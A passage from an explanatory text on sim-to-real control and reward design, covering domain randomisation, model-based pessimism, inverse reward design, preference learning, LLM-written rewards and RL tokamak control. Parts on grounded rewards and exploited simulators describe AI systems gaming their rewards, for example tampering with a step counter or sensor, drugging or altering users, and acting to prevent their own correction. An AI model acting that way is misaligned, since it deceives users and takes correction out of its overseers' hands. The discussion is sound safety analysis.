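Calibration can adjust only the terms that the simulator already has. A *residual model* adds a learned correction,

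$$\hat f(s,a) = f_{\text{sim}}(s,a) + g(s,a),$$

where engineers fit $g$ to the differences between the recorded motion and the simulator's predictions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* gives the example of a network that corrects the simulated air forces on a fast drone. The physics does most of the work, so $g$ has less to learn than a complete model would. But it needs hardware data from the states that the policy will visit. Elsewhere it is as unreliable as any other fitted model, and a policy can exploit its errors too.

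### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomisation* accepts that the simulator is wrong and trains the policy in many versions of it. At the start of each run, the program draws uncertain parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays, from a distribution $\rho$ that the designer chose. The learner then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi, \hat r, f_\xi)\right].$$

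A controller gains little from exploiting an error that only a few versions of the simulator contain. In the example with 10,000 candidates and no software fault, suppose the designer scores each controller in 16 simulators with independent errors and averages the scores. The standard deviation of the error drops from 4 to 1, and the winner's true score rises from 56.9 to 61.0, close to the best available.

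Randomising a simulator's parameters doesn't remove errors that all the versions share. The fish's unrestricted policy still fluttered in simulations with randomised fluid coefficients, because thrust in every version depended only on the tail's speed.

According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), visual randomisation dates from 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures and lighting located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2018, researchers extended randomisation to masses, friction and delays, and it later helped a robot hand manipulate a Rubik's Cube. But randomisation alone wasn't enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. Its engineers first had to improve the motor model and then randomise what was still uncertain.

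### Why wide ranges make controllers timid

A single policy has to work in every version of the simulator, so the most extreme versions limit how strongly it can correct errors. Let a cart's deviation follow $x_{t+1} = x_t + m\,u_t$, where $m$ is the motor's strength. The rule $u = -kx$ multiplies the deviation by $1 - mk$ at each step. If the designer knows $m = 1$, a gain of $k = 1$ removes the deviation in one step.

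If motor strength $m$ can be as high as 5, the gain $k$ has to stay below 0.4. At higher gains, the strongest motors overshoot by more each time, and those runs dominate the average return. Below 0.4, a motor of ordinary strength removes less than 40% of the deviation in each step. A policy that is given its last push and the resulting movement can infer $m$ and correct its gain, so many policies trained with randomisation take recent history as an input.

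*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared randomisation with calibration on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass of 2 and length of 1.5 stood in for the real machine, and the engineer's first guess was 1 for both. Policies trained on that guess scored about −771, where higher is better. Randomising over a range wide enough to include the true values gave −749, while calibrating from ten measurement runs without randomisation gave −344. After calibration, randomising by 50% around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

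The paper interprets its result narrowly because its simulator had the right equations and only two unknown numbers, which is the best case for measurement. The policies with the widest ranges may also have needed longer training.

Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, tested randomisation on hardware. A car's powertrain sends torque to the wheels through flexible shafts and gears with some play (*backlash*) between the teeth. A sudden change in torque makes the parts knock together and the car shake. The researchers compared a conventional controller designed for a nominal model, a policy trained with randomisation alone, and a combination in which a learned policy adds a limited correction to the conventional controller's command. During training they varied two masses, three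 damping coefficients and the backlash by up to 50% either way.

| Controller | Simulation, random plants | Simulation, extreme plants | Test bench, 5 mm backlash | Test bench, 7.5 mm backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 3.60 | 0.739 | 1.119 |
| Conventional | 0.65 | 1.67 | 0.263 | 0.369 |
| Randomisation alone | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.400 | 0.546 |
| Combination | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.234 | 0.361 |

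The numbers are average tracking errors, so lower is better. The simulated and bench tests followed different procedures, so only numbers in the same column can be compared.

On the bench, the policy trained with randomisation alone had about 50% more error than the conventional controller. Yonezawa and colleagues call its control conservative, partly because of the range of plants it had to learn. The combination did best on the bench, but with the larger backlash it beat the conventional controller by only 2%. Its clearest advantage was on the extreme simulated plants, which the bench tests hardly covered because the researchers deliberately changed only the backlash and the pattern of torque.

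The policy trained with randomisation alone also settled slightly away from its target on the bench. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect this was caused by actuator friction, which their training simulator didn't include.

### Physics that no parameter setting contains

If a simulator leaves out a force, varying its other parameters doesn't add it. Suppose a simulator models the cart on a level track, and the designer randomises the cart's mass. At every mass, a cart at rest on its mark stays there. Suppose the real track has a slight slope that pulls the cart with 2 N. The controller from Bryson's rule pushes back with 100 N per metre of displacement, so the cart settles 2 cm downhill, where the push balances the pull. Training a policy on every mass from 0.5 to 5 kg doesn't teach it to correct this offset, because the simulated cart never drifts off its mark. The conventional controller in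 the powertrain study adds up past errors, which removes this kind of offset.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that, for robots in general, changing a simulator's parameters from their nominal values to $p$ has the same effect as adding a torque $\tau(s; p)$ at the joints, where $s$ is the robot's state. The simulator's equations fix the form of this function, so if the real robot differs from the simulator by a torque of another form, no choice of $p$ reproduces it.

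Instead of randomising the simulator's parameters, one method uses a small, untrained neural network, with new random weights for each run, to compute extra joint torques of up to 50 newton metres from the robot's state. The policy therefore trains under forces that are arbitrary but consistent within a run, and these can take many more forms than varying the simulator's parameters would allow.

To test this in simulation, the researchers commanded a walking speed of 0.8 metres per second and added springs to the joints, which no policy had been trained with. The springs reduced the average speed from 0.42 to 0 metres per second for policies trained with ordinary randomisation, and from 0.83 to 0.36 for those trained with the random networks. The researchers then moved the policies to TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 100 kg. On the laboratory floor, the robot walked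 about equally well with both kinds of policy. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, it fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomisation and stayed up with every policy trained with the random networks.

The evidence comes from only a few trained policies per method, but the failures on the mat are the kind to expect if the argument is right. The method still requires guessing how large the unknown torques are. The researchers also had to leave half of the simulated robots undisturbed, because otherwise the policies didn't learn a proper gait.

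### Training for the worst case

Domain randomisation maximises an average, so it can accept failure in rare cases. A controller that scores 100 on 95% of plants and 0 on the rest averages 95, and beats one that scores 90 on all of them. *Worst-case training* prefers the second controller, because it solves

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\; J(\pi, \hat r, f_\xi),$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of plants that the designer considers possible. One way to approximate this is to train a second learner alongside the first. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes a version in which an adversary applies disturbances to destabilise the main policy.

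If the real plant is in $\Xi$, the policy does at least as well on it as the worst-case score. This guarantee doesn't apply to plants outside $\Xi$. Optimizing for the worst case also makes the policy perform worse on ordinary plants. In the motor example, if $m$ can be anything from 0.2 to 5, the gain with the best worst case is $k = 2/5.2 \approx 0.385$. The weakest motor then leaves 92% of the deviation after each step, the strongest overshoots by 92%, and an ordinary one leaves 62%. Adding one implausible plant to $\Xi$ can therefore make the controller worse on all the plausible ones.

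### Penalising what the model doesn't know

Pessimism, which scores a policy low where data are scarce, also works with learned models. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, both train several networks on the same recorded data. In MOPO, each network predicts the next state along with a standard deviation for its own error. MOPO then subtracts a penalty from the reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

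where $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts and $\lambda$ is a weight. MOReL instead measures how much the networks' predictions disagree, and sends the simulated run to a dead end with a low reward once the disagreement passes a threshold.

The penalty works if it is at least as large as the damage that a model error can do in one step. Let $V$ be a policy's real value and $\tilde V$ its value in the model with the penalty, and suppose the reward itself is correct. If $\lambda u \ge \gamma\left|\mathbb{E}_{f^*}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat f}[V]\right|$ for every state and action, then

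$$V - \tilde V = \lambda u + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{f^*}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat f}[V]\right) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat f}\left[V - \tilde V\right] \;\ge\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat f}\left[V - \tilde V\right].$$

The smallest value of $V - \tilde V$ is therefore at least $\gamma$ times itself, which is impossible for a negative number. So the penalised score never exceeds the real one, and a policy can't get a high penalised score just by exploiting the model's errors. If the condition holds for every policy, the regret is at most twice the total penalty the ideal policy would collect in the model. The method thus performs poorly when the recorded data don't cover good behaviour.

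The guarantee also requires $u$ to track the real error, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. RWM-U, a recent successor, trains walking policies for ANYmal from recorded data and subtracts the disagreement between five predictors from the reward. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, checked whether this disagreement tracks the error. Over 100 steps, larger disagreement usually meant larger error (rank correlation 0.90), but the true outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. A larger $\lambda$ can compensate if the estimates are all too small by the same factor. Singh found that rescaling the uncertainty separately for each prediction length partly fixed the problem.

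Singh also tested whether more accurate learned simulators produce better policies, using a physics simulator in place of the robot. The published model produced policies that walked. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of it on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted that simulator better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. This is another case of objective mismatch, on a more realistic robot than cart-pole. In a secondary test, Singh took a policy already known to walk and ran it inside each learned simulator. The results predicted well which simulators would produce walking policies.

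### Adapting on the machine

A controller can adjust to the machine it runs on instead of preparing for every possible one. In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) split a humanoid's policy into two networks. A planner predicts how the robot's body should move over the next six time steps, and an *inverse dynamics model* chooses the joint commands to produce that movement. A heavy load changes which commands the robot needs but often not the movement it should make. So after training in simulation, the researchers run the robot for about two minutes under the new conditions, then adjust only the inverse dynamics model.

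Learning from the robot's recorded movements requires no reward or expert demonstrations. Even if the robot moved badly, the commands it sent are a correct example of how to produce the movement that followed. For instance, if a push of 10 N moves a loaded cart only half as far as planned, then 10 N is the right push for half the planned distance.

Two minutes of data raised the success rate from 20% to 80% for walking on a slope and from 20% to 100% for pulling a 6 kg laundry basket. These rates are rough because each task had only five trials. On three other hardware tasks, the average error fell by 27%. When the researchers moved policies between two simulators, the average error fell by 25% over five tasks.

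The robot has to stay upright long enough to collect useful data. In simulation, the method improved walking with loads of up to 20 kg, although training had included no more than 6 kg of extra load. At 30 kg the robot fell too soon. The method also has to limit how much the inverse dynamics model changes, because adjusting all its weights instead of a small add-on left the error in three simulated tasks 10% to 29% higher than before adaptation. Because the planner stays fixed, the method can't help much when the new conditions require a different movement.

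### Choosing what to try on the real system

A controller that adapts from its own runs collects data only on the actions it already takes. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that orders the same amount as always and sells out. Its sales data don't show whether customers would have bought more. Similarly, a warehouse robot that always drives slowly collects no data on whether its new tyres would let it brake safely from a higher speed.

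Their simulator stays wrong even after calibration, because it leaves out a hidden variable, such as demand, that changes over time. They compare four strategies for an operator who runs many similar units:

- keep the policy that is best in the simulator
- recalibrate the simulator from that policy's own data
- keep trying other actions on all the units
- run a randomised experiment on a sample of units for a fixed period

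If the system hasn't changed since calibration, none of the other strategies beats the first. But an action the policy never takes might start out as good as the current one and improve by 0.01 points per period. The operator would then lose 0.01 points in the first period, 0.02 in the second and so on, for a total of about 50 points over 100 periods and 201 over 200. Parikh and colleagues prove that in such cases the loss grows with the square of the running time, even with recalibration from the policy's own data.

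Finding such a change means trying actions that score worse in the simulator, and if nothing has changed, they usually are worse. The researchers therefore set a budget for the loss that an experiment may cause. They calculate this loss in the current simulator, so the real loss can exceed the budget if the simulator is wrong about the action. A robot's designer would also need hard safety limits, because one bad trial can break the machine.

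They tested the strategies on simulated vending machines. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few per cent. When mistakes cost a lot and demand changed at only a few machines, recalibrating from the policy's own data could do best. When demand changed at many machines, strategies that included experiments did best in most scenarios, though a method that explored continuously did better when the change was slowest.

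## Can the objective be learned or generated instead of written?

Designers who can't put numbers on what they want can instead show a program good behaviour, write a rough reward for a few familiar settings, say which of two runs is better, or describe the task to a language model. Each method still relies on human input, and mistakes in that input affect the learned behaviour just as mistakes in a written reward do.

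### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse optimal control* starts with a controller and asks which cost it minimises. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed this problem in 1964. For the 1 kg cart, Lee's formulas for the best gains also work backwards:

$$\frac{q_p}{r} = k_p^2, \qquad \frac{q_v}{r} = k_d^2 - 2k_p.$$

Suppose an operator pushes back with 100 N for each metre of displacement and brakes with about 14.1 N for each metre per second of velocity. The formulas give $q_p/r = 10{,}000$ and $q_v/r = 0$, the same ratios as Bryson's rule gave. If the operator brakes with only 10 N for each metre per second, $q_v/r$ is −100. Either the operator's objective rewards speed or the braking isn't optimal, and we can't tell which from the gains alone.

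The calculation recovers only the ratios between the weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best controller unchanged. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* that most studies avoid this problem by fixing the effort weights $R$. Their method recovers $R$ when the other weights are known, but if two motors always push in a fixed proportion, part of $R$ stays undetermined.

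Some costs also differ by more than scale and still produce the same behaviour. If we add a term $c\,p\,v$ to the cart's cost, where $p$ is position and $v$ is velocity, the term adds up to $-c\,p_0^2/2$ over any run that starts at $p_0$ and ends on the mark at $p = 0$. This is potential-based shaping in continuous time. Because the total is the same for every path between those two points, the term doesn't change which path is best, and watching the operator would not reveal $c$.

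Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to other kinds of plant and reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme example of the ambiguity: a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. Learning algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing among rewards that explain the same behaviour.

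Methods that learn the objective from people's behaviour also need a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. A common assumption is that people choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the best return available after that action. If $\beta = 1$ and one action is worth one point more than another, people choose it about 2.7 times as often under this model. Real people often take risks or discount the future in ways that the standard models leave out.

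*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, under the standard behavioural models, ambiguity about the true reward does no harm if the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned. It also shows that the learned reward is not guaranteed to produce good behaviour in a new environment, and that even a slightly wrong discount factor or dynamics model can make the learned reward very wrong.

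In the cart example, an error in the model causes an error in the inferred objective. For a cart of mass $m$, the second formula becomes $q_v/r = k_d^2 - 2mk_p$. An operator with gains $k_p = 100$ and $k_d = 20$ controls a 2 kg cart optimally for an objective with no penalty on speed. An engineer who thinks the cart weighs 1 kg would infer $q_v/r = 400 - 200 = 200$ from those gains, instead of the correct value of 0.

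If the engineer designs a controller for the same cart with the same wrong mass, the two mistakes cancel and the gains are again 100 and 20. But if the engineer uses the inferred cost function for a 0.1 kg cart and enters its mass correctly, the braking gain is 14.8, more than three times the 4.5 the operator would have wanted.

Learning a reward from demonstrations still requires a good dynamics model. An engineer who only wants to imitate the operator on the same machine can tolerate a wrong reward, but then gains little from having an objective. The engineer also has to choose which quantities the reward may contain.

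### A written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, rather than as a definition of what to do in every situation.

Let a run's return be $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as squares of grass crossed and $w$ holds their weights. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$, where they lead to average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in $\tilde M$, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

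$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{v}\exp(\beta\,w^\top\phi_v).$$

The sum runs over every reward $v$ the designer could have written, and $\phi_v$ are the feature counts that $v$ would have produced. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for every square it crosses. On the training map, it can take a dirt path of six squares or a four-square shortcut that includes two grass squares. The designer writes a reward that makes it take the dirt path. The true extra penalty for a grass square is either 3 points or nothing, and both were equally likely beforehand.

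If grass carries an extra 3-point penalty, the dirt path returns −6 and the shortcut −10. With $\beta = 1$, a designer choosing between a reward that leads to the dirt path and one that leads to the shortcut would pick the dirt reward 98% of the time. If grass carries no extra penalty, the shortcut returns −4 and the designer would pick the dirt reward 12% of the time. Seeing the designer pick the dirt reward therefore raises the probability of the grass penalty from 50% to 89%.

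Suppose the robot's new surroundings contain lava, which the designer never considered. The true weight on a lava square could be 5, 0 or −5, each with probability one third. No run on the training map touches lava, so this weight multiplies zero in both $\tilde\phi$ and every $\phi_v$. The formula therefore leaves the three probabilities unchanged, even if the designer's written reward assigned lava a weight of zero.

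On the new map, the direct route crosses five squares, two of them lava, and a detour crosses nine squares of dirt.

| Route | Lava weight 5 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | −5 | −15 | −5 | −15 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot drives through the lava if it follows the written reward, and also if it maximises the average reward over the three possibilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst reward weights that are still plausible, which makes it take the detour.

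In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots went wrong when the classifier labelled a lava square as the target. The new method had to fit a weighted sum of the raw readings to behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which was difficult because the labels aren't a linear function of those readings.

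The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar squares are worth 5 points each, the robot gives up 14 points by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer. The method also fails if no combination of the chosen features comes close to the true reward. The researchers supplied the rewards in the study themselves instead of having other people write them.

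*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the program ask its user to choose between candidate reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice's shopping program correctly buys a $7 non-stop flight, so she doesn't notice that her reward fails to account for whether a flight is overnight. The program then offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals that she dislikes overnight flights, which the best flight in the training set could not have shown.

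With simulated designers, even randomly chosen small questions gave better results than plain inverse reward design after as few as five answers. But the answers still concern behaviour in the training environment, so if that environment contains no lava, they can't show what reward lava should have.

The best evidence from human participants comes from a variant of this approach that makes rewards easier to write. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to tune a separate reward for each environment, then used the Bayesian formula to find weights that fit all of them. People took 51% less time this way than when they tuned a single reward for all the environments at once, and the resulting weights led to 70% less regret in new environments. The tasks were grid navigation and moving a robot arm around a person and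 fragile objects.

The gain was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, the two methods did about equally well. In the grid study, participants saw the correct path on the screen and had to find weights that reproduced it. This tests whether people can translate a known answer into numbers, which is easier than working out what they want.

### Learning from comparisons

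People can often tell which of two runs is better even if they couldn't perform either. Most methods that learn from such judgements use the *Bradley–Terry model*. If $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the total feature counts of two runs, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(w^\top\Phi_1 - w^\top\Phi_2)\right)}.$$

Equal returns give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts $w$ to make the recorded answers as likely as possible, by minimising

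$$-\sum\left[y\log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first run and 0 otherwise. In other systems a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

Designers learn most about a trade-off from comparisons that people find hard. If passengers are evenly split between a 10-minute trip with one sudden stop and a 12-minute trip with none, avoiding a sudden stop is worth two minutes to them. But everyone prefers a parked car to a crash, so asking about that pair 1,000 times shows only that the gap is large. Once a model trained on the answers puts the gap at 10 points, raising it to 10 million lowers the training loss by less than 0.00005 per answer. To learn how many kilometres of travel would offset a collision, designers have to ask about journeys long enough to make people hesitate.

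*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that different rewards can fit comparisons between clips equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, if all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every clip's return by the same amount, so the constant can't be inferred from the comparisons. But if a crash ends the run, that constant can determine whether the policy tries to keep going or to crash as soon as possible.

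A reward model can also predict nearly all the answers correctly and still produce a terrible policy. As with the car on the motorway ramp, the average error can be small even when the error is large in a rare situation where a policy can stay. If that situation makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, an overall average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an average error of up to $\varepsilon/p$ in that situation.

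More comparisons reduce $\varepsilon$, but how small it must be depends on the rarest situation in which a policy could end up staying. Overall closeness between rewards is a poor guide for the same reason. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can be numerically close and still very dissimilar.

The usual way to correct a learned reward model is to train a policy on it, ask people to judge the policy's runs, add their answers to the data, and repeat. This catches a driving policy that parks instead of driving, but only after people have seen it park. On hardware, each round takes time and may involve dangerous runs. Designers still choose which runs to show, what the reward model can observe, and whose answers count.

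### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward as computer code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round. The system trained a policy on each, scored the policies, and returned the best reward to GPT-4 with a summary of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training. GPT-4 then revised that reward to produce the next 16. Each task had five searches of five rounds, for a total of 400 candidate rewards.

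Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since their detailed results show Eureka matching or beating the human level on 24 of the 29 tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which should have put Eureka at a disadvantage.

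Eureka relies on people to supply the objective, a *fitness function* that scores each finished policy. On the 20 two-handed tasks, this function only records success or failure. GPT-4 searches for a dense reward that trains a learner to score highly on the fitness function. This automates the trial and error that most practitioners already do by hand, but unlike many of them, Eureka keeps the true score separate from the reward it is tuning.

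Later systems mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the attempts in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to decide which to develop further. This lets the language model draw on more of the earlier results, and the paper reports strong results on 17 control tasks. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) evaluates rewards in three stages to reduce the computation needed to train a policy for every candidate. In the paper's robot navigation tests, its rewards produced better policies than hand-designed rewards or those from earlier automatic methods.

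These methods help most when the score is easy to write but the shaping is hard, as when a robot hand has to turn a cup. They help less with a car that has to balance speed, comfort and safety, because nobody knows how to write down that balance.

### Comparing imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a language model can balance an objective correctly from a description alone, without training any policies. The model reproduced a simple traffic objective perfectly but did badly on an insulin objective, even with a very detailed description. Their method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), combines language models with comparisons.

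First, two copies of a language model hold a conversation, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. The conversation produces a few measurable features, code to compute each one, and a guess at the plausible range of each feature's total over a run. For an epidemic, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

EARS then draws random totals from those ranges, so each imagined run is a short list of numbers. It asks which of two runs is better and learns the weights from the answers. To ask fewer questions, it picks pairs on which the reward functions consistent with earlier answers disagree most. The two runs differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

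In the most practical version, a language model reads a written description of the objective and answers the questions itself. The table compares this with having a model write the whole reward from the same description. The scores are trajectory alignment coefficients, where 1 means the reward ranks runs exactly as the true objective does.

| True objective | Ordinary description: direct | Ordinary description: EARS | Detailed description: direct | Detailed description: EARS |
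|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic: strict, steady rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Driving: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Driving: speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Direct prompting also gave poor alignment on a sixth objective, which weighs infections against lockdown strictness. Adding detail often did not help. One possible reason is that writing a reward requires choosing all the weights at once, whereas a comparison involves one concrete trade-off at a time.

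EARS improved most over the direct method on insulin and health risk, where the direct method's scores were erratic. EARS failed on driving with safe distances, so good features and many comparisons aren't always enough. It also needs far more language model calls than the direct method. All the experiments used Gemini 3, and a stronger model might do better with either method.

No people answered the comparison questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether experts can judge imagined runs, many of which may be physically impossible. They also didn't train policies on the learned rewards. They measured alignment on 500 runs collected while a policy was learning from the *true* reward. The test therefore doesn't include the strange behaviour that a learner might discover by optimising the wrong reward, and a reward could score 0.95 and still have a loophole.

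A perfect score also shows only that the reward matches the description. The model perfectly reproduced the average-speed driving objective, which led Pan and colleagues' larger networks to stop a car on the ramp. Under EARS, people still have to write the task description, decide what the controller can observe, and say what they want in enough detail for someone or something to answer the questions.

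### Rewards grounded in measurements

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should depend less on human judgement. They object to rewards based on what they call prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

They propose *grounded rewards*, which measure what happened. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who ate the cake, not from an expert who judged the recipe by reading it. Other signals they list include heart rate, exam results, profit and energy use. According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver again argued against relying on human data in an interview with *WIRED* in April 2026.

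Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to select and combine measurements, since no single measurement captures what a user wants. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination in response. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

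In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) replies that a capable system can raise any of these measurements in ways the user would hate. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or bribe whoever marks the exam. Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found one yet.

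Silver suggested in a podcast that a system told to make paperclips would detect when people became distressed and switch to rewarding another combination of signals, though he didn't claim to have solved the problem. Byrnes objects that the distress signals are measurements too, so a system could raise its reward by forcing people to look happy or altering them so that they do. And if every available combination of signals rewards something dangerous, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help.

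Byrnes uses examples, not a proof, to support the claim that every combination is dangerous. Even so, the burden of proof is on the proposal, because it describes how to adjust a reward but doesn't give one that would withstand strong optimisation. The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that adjustment can work, but only if people correct the objective before the machine has done much damage and the machine lets them do so.

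An ordinary motor controller meets the second condition, because it can't plan ways to stop an engineer from switching it off. Control engineers have also always used grounded rewards, since a cart's position sensor measures a consequence. These rewards still have the step-counter problem. If the sensor reads zero whenever dirt covers it, a cart can score perfectly by parking in the dirt. The engineer can see this happen, clean the sensor or change the reward, and train again. Byrnes agrees that this kind of debugging works today, but expects it to fail once a system can foresee the correction and act to prevent it.

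## What happened when learned controllers ran fusion machines?

Several fusion teams have trained policies in simulators, run them on real machines, and published the errors from both. Their results show how flaws in an objective or a model affect control of the real machine.

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a *plasma*, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. A large electric current runs through the plasma around the ring. Magnetic control means setting the voltages of the surrounding coils so that the plasma's current, position and cross-section follow the physicists' plan. A tall, narrow cross-section keeps heat in better but makes the plasma vertically unstable. A small shift up or down grows exponentially, like the tilt of a balanced pole, and can end in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma that may damage the machine.

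Engineers conventionally calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate PID loops to correct the plasma's current and position. Another loop corrects the shape, which software must reconstruct from magnetic readings during the experiment because no sensor measures it directly. Engineers must redo much of this work for each new plasma shape.

### One network for 19 coils

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these loops with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network read 92 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It learned entirely in a simulator called FGE, usually in one to three days. On the machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network.

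In the main hardware test, the policy stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and changed its current. The typical error was 0.62 kA for the current, which was up to 150 kA, and 0.75 cm for the shape. The team had considered errors of 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable goals. In another experiment, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

FGE describes the plasma's pressure and current profiles with simple curves instead of modelling how heat and current spread through it. As a form of domain randomisation, Degrave and colleagues varied the parameters of those curves and the plasma's electrical resistance from run to run, within ranges taken from past experiments.

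The reward for one policy covered only the plasma's position and current, leaving its shape unspecified. The policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution to the stated problem, but it would be useless to a physicist who wanted a tall plasma.

### Rewarding the worst-controlled quantity

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to make these policies more accurate, partly by changing the reward. For each quantity, the designer chooses a *good* error, which earns the full score of 1, and a *bad* error, which earns 0.1. An error $e$ then scores

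$$q(e) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(e-\text{good})/(\text{bad}-\text{good})}}\right).$$

For the plasma's shape, the original thresholds were 0.5 cm and 5 cm. Tracey and colleagues narrowed them to 0 and 2.5 cm.

| Shape error | Score with original thresholds | Score with narrow thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 cm | 0.68 | 0.29 |
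| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

With the original thresholds, reducing the error below 0.5 cm doesn't raise a policy's score. With the narrow ones, any reduction raises it, but a policy that is 5 cm off scores almost zero, and the score gives little indication of how to improve.

A function called SmoothMax combines the scores into one reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,q_i\,e^{\alpha q_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha q_i}}.$$

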